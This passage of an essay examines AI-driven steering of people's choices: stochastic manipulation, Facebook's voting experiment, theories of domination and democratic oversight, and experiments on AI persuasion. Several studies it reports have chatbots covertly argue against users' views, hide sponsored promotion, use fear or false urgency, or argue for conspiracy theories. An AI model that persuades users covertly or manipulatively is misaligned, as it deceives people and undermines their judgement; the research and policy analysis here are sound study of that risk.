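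Benn and Lazar apply this distinction to complaints about privacy, exploitation and manipulation, and each time they find the structural version stronger. In the case of exploitation, one person's data is worth almost nothing, so free access to a search engine looks like a fair exchange for it. They compare the company to a collector who buys the pieces of a priceless jigsaw from millions of people and then pays to assemble it. Each person has only one piece, which has many duplicates. No single seller has lost much, but together the users have given up control of what Benn and Lazar call the "means of prediction", and with it the decision about what anyone may learn from the data.

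They treat manipulation the same way. They count it as manipulation to change someone's behaviour by undermining her ability to choose well for her own goals, for instance by exploiting her emotions or biases. Unlike Susser and colleagues, who define online manipulation as covert, they think it can be done openly. Some targeted advertising would count as manipulation. They consider manipulation more serious when it is more likely to succeed and when it leads to a much worse choice. Online advertisements rarely change what a given person does, and when they do, the result is usually only a slightly different purchase. Even a changed vote makes almost no difference to the voter, because one vote hardly ever decides an election. They make an exception for people whose whole view of the world has changed because of what a recommender showed them.

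The point about votes seems wrong. A voter tricked by a campaign into voting against her convictions has a serious complaint even if her candidate would have lost anyway, because the vote was hers to cast. But the low success rate is enough to support their main claim that a critic who looks only at individuals will find many small wrongs and miss the power that produces them.

### Stochastic manipulation

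Influence that rarely changes any one person can still reliably change a group, and Benn and Lazar call this stochastic manipulation. ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) Suppose a message has a probability p of changing what a person does, and N people receive it. If they respond independently, the steerer should expect to change pN of them, with a standard deviation of

√(Np(1 − p)).

If a steerer has a 0.1% chance (p) of moving each of ten million people (N), it can expect to move 10,000 of them, with a standard deviation of about 100. It is nearly certain to move between 9,700 and 10,300 people, even though it is unlikely to move any particular person. In practice it would be less sure of the total, because it has to estimate p.

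People are especially exposed to steering when they fail to coordinate. In one of Benn and Lazar's examples, each shopper who follows Amazon's Prime badge may get a good product, but together their purchases can put Amazon's competitors out of business. Elections are the clearest case, since a fraction of a percentage point of the vote can decide them.

### Facebook's 2010 voting message

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook ran an experiment on 61 million adult users. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, report that about 60 million saw a message at the top of their feed. It encouraged them to vote, linked to a list of polling places, and had an "I Voted" button with a running count. It also showed the faces of up to six friends who had clicked the button. Another 611,000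 users saw the message without the faces, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public records of who had voted.

Users who saw the message with faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than users who saw no message. That is about one extra voter for every 256 users, with a 95% interval from roughly one in 140 to one in 1,800. The message without faces had no detectable effect.

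Bond and colleagues estimate that the message directly produced about 60,000 extra votes. Multiplying 0.39% by 60 million would give 234,000, but they counted only users of the kind they could match to a voting record, since they couldn't tell whether the rest responded in the same way. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, spell out the method. They multiply the effect by the number of matched users who got the message, then divide by 0.40, because the available records covered about 40% of registered voters. For 2010 that means

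0.0039 × 6.2 million ÷ 0.40 ≈ 60,000.

The message's effect also seems to have spread to recipients' close friends. A user became about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote for each close friend who received the message. This added an estimated 280,000 votes, for a total of 340,000, or 0.14% of the voting-age population. The indirect estimate depends on more assumptions, such as how to identify close friends from their activity on the site. Jones and colleagues analysed a repeat of the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and found a direct effect of 0.24 points, with a 95% interval that only just excluded zero (0.03 to 0.44). They estimated 270,000 extra votes in all.

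Few people would call this reminder manipulative, since its purpose was obvious and no model decided who should get it. It matters because it shows what a company in Facebook's position could do. Bond and colleagues note that George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. At the direct rate they measured, a company could produce 537 votes by showing the message only to about 138,000 supporters of one candidate. If its model could find only a group that favoured the candidate by 60 to 40, it would need to reach about 690,000 people to gain the same margin. The recipients would have no grounds for complaint, since each would have seen an honest reminder to vote, and the people who didn't get one wouldn't know.

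A consultancy seems to have tried something similar by discouraging people from voting. *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, by Pham, Rubel and Castro, discusses Cambridge Analytica's work in the 2010 election in Trinidad and Tobago, where the main parties draw their support from different ethnic groups. The firm promoted a protest movement called "Do So!", which urged young people not to vote. In a recorded sales presentation, its chief executive, Alexander Nix, said the campaign addressed all young people but the firm expected only those of African descent to stay at home. It expected those of Indian descent, whose community tended to back the firm's client, to obey their parents and vote. He claimed that this swung the election by about 6%. Nix later denied that the firm had ever suppressed votes, and he had a reputation for exaggeration, so the 6% is weak evidence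 of what the campaign achieved. The plan he described is still a clear example of steering by prediction, because it relied on predicting that two groups would respond differently to the same message.

Pham and colleagues argue that the campaign wronged young voters as a group. In their view, each person who abstained might stand by her decision, but the group could not endorse losing its influence. Yet the group was divided between the parties, so it is hard to know what it would endorse. Benn and Lazar avoid this difficulty by objecting to a few people holding such power over everyone else. Their objection also applies to a company that could run such a campaign but hasn't.

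### Whether a long shot shows less disrespect

Benn and Lazar don't think stochastic manipulation gravely wrongs the individuals it reaches. They think manipulation is wrong partly because it affects a person's autonomy and partly because the manipulator disrespects her by placing himself above her. If he succeeds, the effect on her autonomy is the same whatever the odds were. But they hold that he shows her less disrespect if he was unlikely to succeed.

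In a story version of their argument, a manipulator sways Ben, who was almost certain to give in, and Bea, who was very unlikely to. He also tries and fails to sway 24 other people who were as unlikely to give in as Bea. They say failed attempts aren't much less wrong than successful ones with the same odds. So if swaying Bea were as wrong as swaying Ben, each of the 24 failures would be nearly as wrong as swaying Ben. That is hard to believe, so they conclude that swaying Bea was less wrong than swaying Ben.

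The premise about failed attempts is doubtful. The 24 people lost no autonomy, and on this account the loss of autonomy is a large part of what makes manipulation wrong. The failed attempts may therefore be much less wrong than the successful one on Bea, and if so, the argument gives no reason to rank Bea's complaint below Ben's.

The odds are also a poor guide to the manipulator's attitude. A fraudster who emails a million people, knowing that about one in ten thousand will send him their savings, respects his victims no more than a fraudster who spends a month working on one widow. He would take everybody's savings if he could. Long odds are a sign of respect only when they result from restraint, as when a campaigner picks a mild message because she wants people to feel free to ignore it. A system that keeps whichever message moves the most people isn't restrained in this sense, even if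 its best message sways only one person in 256.

If this is right, stochastic manipulation wrongs individuals more seriously than Benn and Lazar allow. Their structural complaint would still hold as a further objection, since it doesn't depend on how serious those wrongs are.

### Three demands on power

Power isn't always bad, so a critic has to explain what makes it objectionable. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) defines power over someone as the ability to affect their interests, options, or beliefs and desires. This power is greater when its effects are larger, when they reach more areas of a person's life, and when fewer people hold it over more of the population. Facebook's voting message had a tiny effect on one decision a user makes every couple of years, but a single company delivered it to 60 million people.

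On this account, exercising power raises three objections whatever its purpose. It can restrict people's freedom, it puts some people above others, and it can take decisions about shared life away from those who share it. Good results may outweigh these objections, but Lazar thinks they can be fully answered only if the power meets three demands.

The first demand is that the power have a justified aim. The next concerns how the holder uses it. People in similar situations should get similar treatment, and they should be able to find out why a decision was made and contest it. Someone should also be able to remove officials who persistently abuse their position. The last demand concerns who holds the power. Whoever governs an institution needs the authority to do so, and the more the institution pervades people's lives, the more important it is that this authority comes from those people.

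Contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic shows why the last demand is separate. Phone apps could identify people who had been near an infected person, and seemed likely to work best if they shared this information with human contact tracers. That could have created a central record of who had met whom. To work properly on most phones, the apps had to use a Bluetooth protocol from Apple and Google, and the two companies chose a design that kept the information from the tracers. They may have struck the right balance between privacy and public health, but Lazar objects that the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries. People who wouldn't trust their government with a list of their contacts may welcome the companies' choice, but it protected them only because the companies happened to share their view.

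### The kindly master

Republican philosophers, named for the Roman republic rather than a modern party, think that this kind of dependence is itself a loss of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of republicanism describes their ideal of liberty as independence from arbitrary power. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, explains it through the Roman example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave does as he likes, but he is still unfree because he can do so only while the master allows it.

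Isaiah Berlin compared freedom to a set of open doors, including doors that a person has no wish to go through. Pettit adds that a person is free only if no doorkeeper could shut the doors at will. Berlin counted the unwanted doors because, if freedom meant only being able to do what one prefers, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Likewise, a user's contentment with her feed doesn't show that she is free of the company's power.

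The idea of domination fits some kinds of steering better than others. Pettit counts removing an option, penalising it, or misleading someone about it as interference. A company that can hide a user's posts from her friends clearly has this power over what she says. A health service that sends her a true message about a flu shot doesn't interfere in any of these ways. A steerer with a one in 256 chance of changing her decision also has little power over it.

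The republican objection is stronger when applied to citizens collectively, since a steerer with very little control over any one voter may still be able to decide an election. In *Digital Domination*, Aytac (2022) argues that social media companies hold power over people as citizens because they control which political speech others see. Aytac calls this quasi-public domination, in which a private company holds power that affects people's part in public life. On this view, a company that lobbies the state is like someone who persuades a slave's master to treat him badly, whereas a social media company is like a second master. The comparison is exaggerated, since a citizen can still go to a meeting or write to a newspaper. But it explains why a private company's power over public debate may need the kind of checks that people usually demand of a state.

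The company can't answer the objection by being neutral. Aytac points out in *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* that a ranking which mirrors what users already like will keep minority opinions hard to find, while one that promotes them will give a misleading picture of what most people think. Each ranking reflects a different idea of political equality, so someone has to choose between them, and at present a few executives make that choice.

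### Newspapers, leaving and good results

Newspaper owners, advertisers and governments influenced whole populations long before social media. Benn and Lazar themselves say that targeted online advertising generally works little better than other advertising. These points show that AI didn't create this kind of power, but not that the older kinds were acceptable. Pettit, for example, thinks that a free society needs some limits on who controls the mass media.

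Personalised steering is also harder to answer than a newspaper. A rival can read the same front page as everyone else and print a reply, but only the company running a personalised feed can see all its versions. The company can also run experiments to learn how well its influence works, while everyone else has to guess. Benn and Lazar compare this to living among people who may or may not be robots under someone's remote control. Even if very few are robots, nobody can argue in good faith with a neighbour who might be one. This suspicion can damage public debate even where the steering has no effect.

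A second reply is that users can leave, but leaving protects a user only from the feed, not from the government that other users elect. Staying but withholding her data doesn't help much either, since, as Benn and Lazar note, a model may need data from only about a fifth of the population. Enough people leaving at once does put pressure on a company, but they would have to organise, and for many of them the feed is the easiest place to do that.

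The most serious reply is that good results can make power legitimate. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is justified if people who follow its directives do better at what they already have reason to do than they would by working things out for themselves. A health service might well pass this test for vaccinations. Pham and colleagues accept a version of the idea and mention the US Federal Reserve as a body whose competence helps justify its independence from elections.

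But Raz had in mind directives that people recognise and decide to follow. A patient who doesn't know that a model picked her message isn't following anyone's directive. Expert bodies also have to earn trust through a record that outsiders can examine, and a steerer that keeps its experiments secret can't build one. Good results therefore support a claim to legitimacy only if someone other than the steerer can check them.

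### What democratic authorisation would require

Any remedy needs somebody strong enough to hold steerers to common standards. Benn and Lazar see a danger in this, because they think giving governments the same access to people's digital lives would be even worse than leaving it with the companies. Pettit's general answer is that a state avoids dominating its citizens if they share control over it equally. Law and entrenched rights should limit what officials can do, citizens should have the information and the means to challenge them, and voters should be able to replace lawmakers.

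He offers a test for whether this control is good enough. People who lose a political decision should be able to put it down to tough luck and not to a system rigged against them. The losing side can do that if Facebook reminds everyone to vote, but not if it reminds only the supporters of the side that wins.

For a public agency such as a health service, authorisation would start with a goal that elected politicians set in public, along with limits on method, such as a ban on false statements. The agency would publish its messages, say which groups received them, and report what each achieved. Outside auditors would check those reports. A patient could ask why she got a text, and complain to someone with the power to stop the messages. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on rebalancing power in the age of AI, proposes further safeguards for governments' use of AI, including independent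 boards that can revoke permission and expiry dates for emergency systems. Expiry dates seem particularly useful because a system built for a pandemic is easy to keep running afterwards.

The public also needs the power to change the goal. A legislature might decide that the health service should aim to help patients understand the choice rather than to get as many bookings as possible. Without that power, people can only learn from an audit how the agency is steering them. The staff needn't be elected. Pettit prefers the heads of specialised bodies to be appointed under a clear brief, since elections would tempt them to please their supporters.

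If public opinion authorises an agency to steer people, and the agency can change that opinion, it may have partly created its own mandate. An agency should therefore never steer people's views about its own powers. For example, a health ministry may use a model to remind people about vaccinations, but not to win support for the minister.

A company has no electorate, so it is harder to say who should authorise it. A government could set the goals of a feed by law, but it would then influence what citizens read about the government. Aytac proposes Citizen Boards of Governance, whose randomly selected members would have binding powers over the algorithms of the largest platforms. They would hear opposing sides argue in public and could recruit their own experts. Because membership is random, no permanent elite could take control. Aytac accepts that the plan is more utopian than councils whose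 decisions companies may ignore. The plan also leaves open how a board drawn from one country could govern a feed used in many others. The Loop's *The democratic purpose of social media* lists state funding for public service platforms as another possibility, though these would need protection from the government funding them.

Less ambitious arrangements would still be a large change. A company could state its goal, let outside auditors see all its experiments, and give users a real appeal when it hides their posts. A body independent of both the company and the government could overrule the goal where elections are at stake. A knitting forum that ranks its own posts needs none of these checks, but companies with more power need more of them.

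### The three cases

The flu-shot message comes closest to passing. An elected government gave the health service the task of vaccinating people, the message affects one narrow decision, and voters can replace the government. The service falls short on method because people outside it don't know that it varies the wording, so they can't contest it. It could fix this by publishing the texts and their results and by answering patients who ask. The pharmacy chain that obtained the patient list would still have no authority to send the same texts, even if they led to the same 380 extra vaccinations.

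The social media feed is a case of unaccountable power if it is one of the few that much of a country uses. The company that runs it chose engagement as the goal, and nobody else can change that goal or knows what effect it has. This would be true even if every post were honest and every user were satisfied. The company could give political posts a different weight in the week before an election, and outsiders would have no reliable way to find out.

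The chatbot fails on both method and authority, however good the policy may be. A notice in the chat would answer the users' complaint and part of the non-user's, because she could then see what the company was doing and argue against it, as she might with a newspaper's editorial line. But if much of the electorate used the chatbot, the company would still have far more influence over the vote than any citizen, and it would need outside limits, as the feed does. The company couldn't defend itself by saying that it had barely affected anyone, because changing one vote in 256 among ten million voters would change about 39,000 votes.

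## Whether hidden steering works better than open argument

The figure of one vote in 256 comes from a reminder to vote that Facebook showed openly. Only experiments can show whether a company could influence as many people in secret, and the answer matters for autonomy as well as for elections. The charge that steering undermines people's judgement is weaker if steering works mainly by giving them reasons, as ordinary persuasion does. It is stronger if steering works because people don't notice it, especially on the view that manipulation is hidden influence, though the political objection could hold in either case.

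Hiding an aim is different from giving no reasons, though the two are easy to confuse. A chatbot that secretly argues for a policy gives reasons but hides its aim, while a default that comes with a notice hides nothing but may give no reasons. To test the effect of secrecy, researchers have to vary what people know about the aim while keeping the message the same, and to test the effect of reasons, they have to vary the message. Few experiments isolate either effect.

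### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

The field experiment by Velez and colleagues is the closest test of the secretly persuasive chatbot. Registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota had the chatbot for four weeks before one group's version began arguing covertly against their views on basic income. Everyone else kept an ordinary version. At the end, some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, like those in most earlier experiments.

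Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction (95% interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069), while the single overt conversation moved it by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41). On the five-point scale, those are shifts of 0.05 and 0.49 points. Velez and colleagues also treated a question about a monthly payment of $1,500 as if it were a ballot measure. Stealth persuasion shifted the hypothetical vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, and the overt conversation shifted it by 21 points.

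Secrecy may not be what made the stealth version weak. It rarely got a chance to work, since the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten people in the stealth group never encountered the subject, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics partway through to create more openings. Assignment to the group raised the chance of hearing the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the assignment changed opinions only through those conversations, its effect on the people who heard the argument because of it was about

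0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is twice the average effect, but still only a fifth of what the overt conversation achieved. Length could explain some of the remaining gap, because the sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in the overt one. The stealth effect may also have faded before it was measured, whereas the researchers measured the overt effect straight away. Among people whose chatbot had a chance to raise the subject in the last day before the final survey, the corresponding estimate was 0.14, though Velez and colleagues warn against reading that comparison as causal. The experiment therefore varied the amount of argument as well as whether it was disclosed.

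The study does show that a chatbot can persuade people who know it is trying to. Participants were far more likely to think that the overt chatbot wanted to persuade them than that a chatbot talking about autumn did (a difference of 1.55 standard deviations), but the overt chatbot still changed their minds. The stealth version did not go entirely unnoticed. Its users rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as other participants.

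A smaller experiment within the same study is more worrying. During the four introductory weeks, the researchers paid about 2,900 participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to give some of them a rosy view of it and others a balanced one. The rosy version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A slanted assistant can apparently have a lasting effect when the conversation is about the subject it is slanted on.

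A company's total influence through either method depends on both the effect of each conversation and the number of users who have one. If 9% of users agreed to a single overt conversation and responded like the participants, the average shift across all users would be 0.09 × 0.36, or about 0.03, which is roughly what eight weeks of stealth achieved. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would need overt persuasion to have much effect, but this is right only if enough users agree to listen.

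### Volume, speed and facts

When people do listen, AI is more persuasive than human experts. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which humans or AIs tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 text conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy, such as raising the pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a human or an AI, without being told which it was.

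The AI models moved opinion by about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral topic. They beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and the winners of an online persuasion tournament by 5.6. They also beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had picked the issues, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

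Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for the source of the AI's advantage. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The researchers coached 43 of the debaters for another eight hours, using a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. They also built a slower AI that roughly matched the debaters' length and pace. The ordinary AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The slower AI tied with them, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

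Slowing the AI down cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants also said that its arguments were weaker and that they had learned less, while their sense of being understood fell only about half as much. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted the average persuasive effect very closely. These results fit the idea that people are persuaded by information. The evidence that facts matter is weaker than the evidence that volume and speed do, because the researchers controlled the length and pace of replies but never varied the number of facts separately.

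Even if information is what matters, it doesn't follow that people were reasoning well. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims works out to one about every 23 seconds, which is faster than anyone can check them. Someone who changes her mind may be weighing what she has read, or she may be assuming that a position with so many facts behind it must have some merit. That was a sensible rule of thumb when assembling 37 facts took effort, but it is a poor one when a machine can produce them instantly for either side and has been told to argue for only one.

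In the last of the four experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised an extra 17p per person and the canvassers an extra 6p. The researchers had told the AI to rely on facts about what a donation achieves. But participants also rated it above the canvassers for stirring their emotions and for making them expect to regret not giving, so facts may not explain all of its effect.

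### Arguing for falsehoods

An open argument can still mislead. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. Fact-checking software classed 91% of the theories as false.

Models arguing against the theories did no better on average than models arguing for them, though they should have if people followed the better reasons. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard version had similar results. Participants also thought the version without safeguards was equally unbiased whichever side it took. Costello and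 colleagues conclude that this kind of persuasion depends on claims that look like facts, because people can't check them during a conversation.

Arguing for the truth still had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the last experiment, participants also wrote mock social media posts, and the conversations against conspiracies changed what they said they would share much more than the conversations in favour did. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately half believe.

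In another experiment, researchers told the model to use only accurate information. The share of plainly false claims in its arguments for conspiracies fell from 23% to 6%, and those arguments raised belief by 4.6 points instead of about 12. In about 15% of these conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it began setting out the facts and ended up arguing against it. Even when it did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the effect it had without the instruction. The same instruction did not detectably weaken its arguments against conspiracies.

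So false evidence accounted for much of the effect, but not all of it. A model can also mislead with true statements, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. This is called paltering, and fact-checking each sentence would not catch it.

Participants did respond to reasons once they had them. When a second conversation rebutted the false claims from the first experiment, belief in the theory fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is only partly reassuring, because the correction came immediately and from a source that knew exactly which claims to rebut, and a user at home gets no such debriefing.

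These results count against a simple form of the crux. "It works by giving reasons" can mean that people respond to good reasons or to anything that resembles one. Only the first reading does much to weaken the autonomy objection. If people respond to anything that resembles a good reason, the steerer succeeds by putting them in a faulty state of mind, which is manipulation in Noggle's sense, even if the steerer announces its aim at the start.

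### Manipulative cues

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind distinguish process harm from outcome harm. A model that manipulates someone does process harm by trying to get round her reasoning, whether or not it succeeds. It does outcome harm if it changes what she believes or does in a way that is bad for her. The distinction matters to regulators because European law mainly covers outcomes.

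The study had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of them read cards with one-sided information, and the others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as getting them to favour the riskier of two funds. Under "explicit steering", the researchers also told the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. Under "non-explicit steering", they gave it the goal but did not ask for these cues, and they told it not to deceive anyone.

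Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Both versions changed beliefs about policy more often than the cards did, and both persuaded more people to sign a petition. Despite the difference in how often cues appeared, the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions.

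Some cues may put people off. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged some group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, though, and the model may have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade. Alternatively, the one-sided information that both versions supplied may have done most of the persuading, and the cues may have added little.

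The pattern also varied by subject. With investments, explicit steering strengthened people's existing leanings more often than non-explicit steering did, but it was no better at reversing them. With supplements, only explicit steering reversed preferences more often than the cards did. Non-explicit steering was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences, perhaps because the cards were written as focus-group reviews, or because the model's safeguards made its conversations about health dull. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and America in 22 of 24 comparisons.

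This null result is good evidence that counting manipulative cues is a poor way to predict how much a model will influence people. The model's goal was covert in both versions, so the result doesn't show that hidden influence is weak. It also doesn't count against the view that manipulation is wrong in itself.

### Sponsored books

Hidden steering is much more likely to work in shopping than in politics, because a shopper has already asked for advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book from a large catalogue. They randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored" and promoted them in five ways. Afterwards they asked participants whether the service had favoured any books, and if so, which.

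| How the service promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in naming them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

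(A participant who noticed no favouritism scored zero for accuracy.)

Comparing the third and fourth rows comes close to testing whether hidden steering works better than open argument, since both chatbots had instructions to persuade and only one came with a disclosure. Most of the persuasive effect remained with the disclosure. Disclosure reduced it by 5.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant, and based on the published standard errors, the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to about 12 points.

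The chatbot that tried to hide its persuasion was much less effective than the one that persuaded openly, presumably because it had to push less hard to stay subtle. Still, 40.7% of the people who used it chose a sponsored book, compared with about 20% expected by chance, and hardly any of them could identify which books it had favoured.

That seems hard to reconcile with the tiny effect of hidden steering on views about basic income, probably because the settings differ. Every participant had come to choose a book, so the chatbot never had to wait for a chance to raise the subject. Few people hold firm views about which unfamiliar novel to read. And Salvi and colleagues had picked the sponsored books at random, so people lost little by following the advice.

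Participants could also give up their book for a dollar. About a third kept it, and people the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the rest. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had used a persuasive chatbot. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so labels may not give people the information they would want.

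### Nudges that people know about

Bovens remarked that nudges work best in the dark, and researchers have tested this claim many times. In *Warning* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues used a default to influence hypothetical choices about end-of-life care, and it worked about as well when they told people about it beforehand. Bruns and colleagues set a default for contributions to cutting carbon emissions in a laboratory experiment, and telling people its purpose did not significantly change how much they gave.

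*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications with 15,855 participants. On average, disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones did, by 0.12 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.23. That advantage is doubtful because it disappeared under some corrections for missing studies, though it grew under another, and it also disappeared when the researchers used only experiments that included a group with no nudge. Several of the disclosures also asked participants to help the researchers, so they combined disclosure with an appeal.

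*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) describes one experiment in which greater transparency weakened a nudge, cutting the share of people who went along with it from 62% to 50%. Michaelsen found no other study that reported a weaker nudge after disclosure.

Defaults don't seem to need to be hidden to work. The evidence doesn't support a much broader conclusion, because about 88% of the effects that Bruns and colleagues pooled came from defaults and only two of the studies took place in the field. The experiments also didn't test the kind of disclosure that an AI system steering people would have to make. "We have ticked this box for you" is a much simpler notice than "we predicted that this wording would work on you".

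A default that still works after people are told about it passes Strudler's test, since it doesn't depend on their ignorance of how it works. Disclosure removes the complaint that the influence is hidden, but leaves open whether the default engages anyone's judgement. People may keep the default because they can't be bothered to change it, or equally because they take it as a recommendation, which would be a reason of sorts.

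### Steering without any argument

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, showed that a machine could steer people's choices without saying anything to them. They first trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people in a simple game, so that it could predict what a player would do next. They then trained a second system to influence this simulated player's choices, and tested it on 157 real people.

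On each turn, a player chose a square on the left or the right and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The system decided beforehand which squares would pay, and its goal was to make the player prefer one side. It couldn't reward that side more often, because it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. Players chose the target side 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one would expect when both sides have the same number of rewards.

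Simulations showed that the system placed rewards on the target side when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other side's rewards when the player was likely to miss them. Every reward a player saw was real, but together they formed a misleading sample. In a sense the players reasoned properly from what they saw, like someone who believes a conspiracy theory after hearing only the true facts that favour it.

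The same method worked in two other games. In a test of self-control, players had to press a key at most signals and hold back at a few rare ones. The system rearranged the rare signals, and average errors rose from 9.5 to 11.7. In a game of trust, players could invest money with the system, which decided how much to return. One version, whose goal was to maximise its own earnings, began with generous repayments to win trust and then cut them. Another version, which differed only in having the goal of making earnings equal, narrowed the gap between the two sides.

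Only pennies were at stake, and Dezfouli and colleagues didn't test whether the players would have resisted if they had known they were being steered. Still, a feed is more like these games than like a debate. It influences people by arranging what they see and when, which doesn't depend on a suitable topic coming up. The chatbot experiments can't show that this sort of steering is weak.

### Whether personalisation helps

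Personalising arguments has mattered less than many people feared. The largest study of political persuasion by chatbots, published in *Science* in December 2025, drew on nearly 77,000 British participants and 91,000 conversations (Oxford Internet Institute, 2025). The AI Security Institute, the British government body that helped to run the study, reports that it covered 19 models and more than 700 political issues. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports that conversations moved opinion by around 10 points out of 100 and that models which included more facts persuaded better, but that tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and demographics had little effect. In the undisclosed experiment on Reddit, profiling the posters made no clear difference either.

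The evidence is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and others in which messages written to suit a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones, and suggest that different definitions of personalisation may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Velez and colleagues mention an experiment in which the effect of targeting political messages depended on the issue. Random and targeted messages both moved opinion on basic income, but only targeted ones clearly moved it on an immigration policy.

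Choosing whom to talk to may matter more than tailoring the message. Costello and colleagues used machine learning to sort their participants by how easily their beliefs moved. In the least movable quarter, belief in a theory was 17.5 points higher after hearing the case for it than after hearing the case against it. In the most movable quarter, the gap was 39.1 points. People who trusted AI were easier to move in both directions, and frequent users of AI were harder to move. A steerer that could find the movable people would gain a lot even if it told all of them the same thing. Uplift models are designed to find such people, and an experiment that only compares tailored with untailored messages would not measure this gain.

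If tailoring adds little, the autonomy objection loses some force, because a steerer has less to gain from studying each person's weaknesses. But the objection still applies to a steerer that picks out the people who trust it most and argues only with them, because this exploits their trust.

### What the experiments leave out

Nearly all these studies paid people to pay attention. Simon argues that getting attention is the hard part of persuasion outside the laboratory, and there is good evidence for this. Velez and colleagues report Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and in about one in ten thousand the user asked for a voting recommendation. People who do raise politics are also likely to be the most engaged, and so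 perhaps the hardest to persuade.

Those figures could change quickly if people start routinely asking chatbots about politics. They are also only partly reassuring, because a company could steer people on other subjects, such as which product, doctor or news source to choose, and people often ask for such advice. The chatbot in the field experiment was also given only a single, cautious instruction, whereas a determined company could train a model for persuasion or slant the sources it draws on.

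Long-term effects are almost unknown. Most of the experiments measured opinion within minutes, and even eight weeks is short compared with the years that someone may spend with one assistant. Over such a period, an assistant might influence people without arguing for anything. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes research at the AI Security Institute in which people came to seek more companionship from AI while enjoying it less. That looks like a change in what people want, which a survey of opinions before and after a conversation wouldn't detect.

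Ethics committees also rightly stop researchers from seriously harming participants. People in these studies risked a small bonus or chose between invented supplements, and the researchers told them the truth afterwards. Nobody knows whether people would be more careful with their savings or would lose more.

These experiments also lacked competition, since one persuader spoke and no opponent replied. In an election, both parties could use equally good systems. Their efforts might largely cancel out, or each might persuade only the people who had chosen to listen to it. The average shift after a one-sided conversation is therefore a poor guide to what would happen when both sides compete.

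### What would change minds

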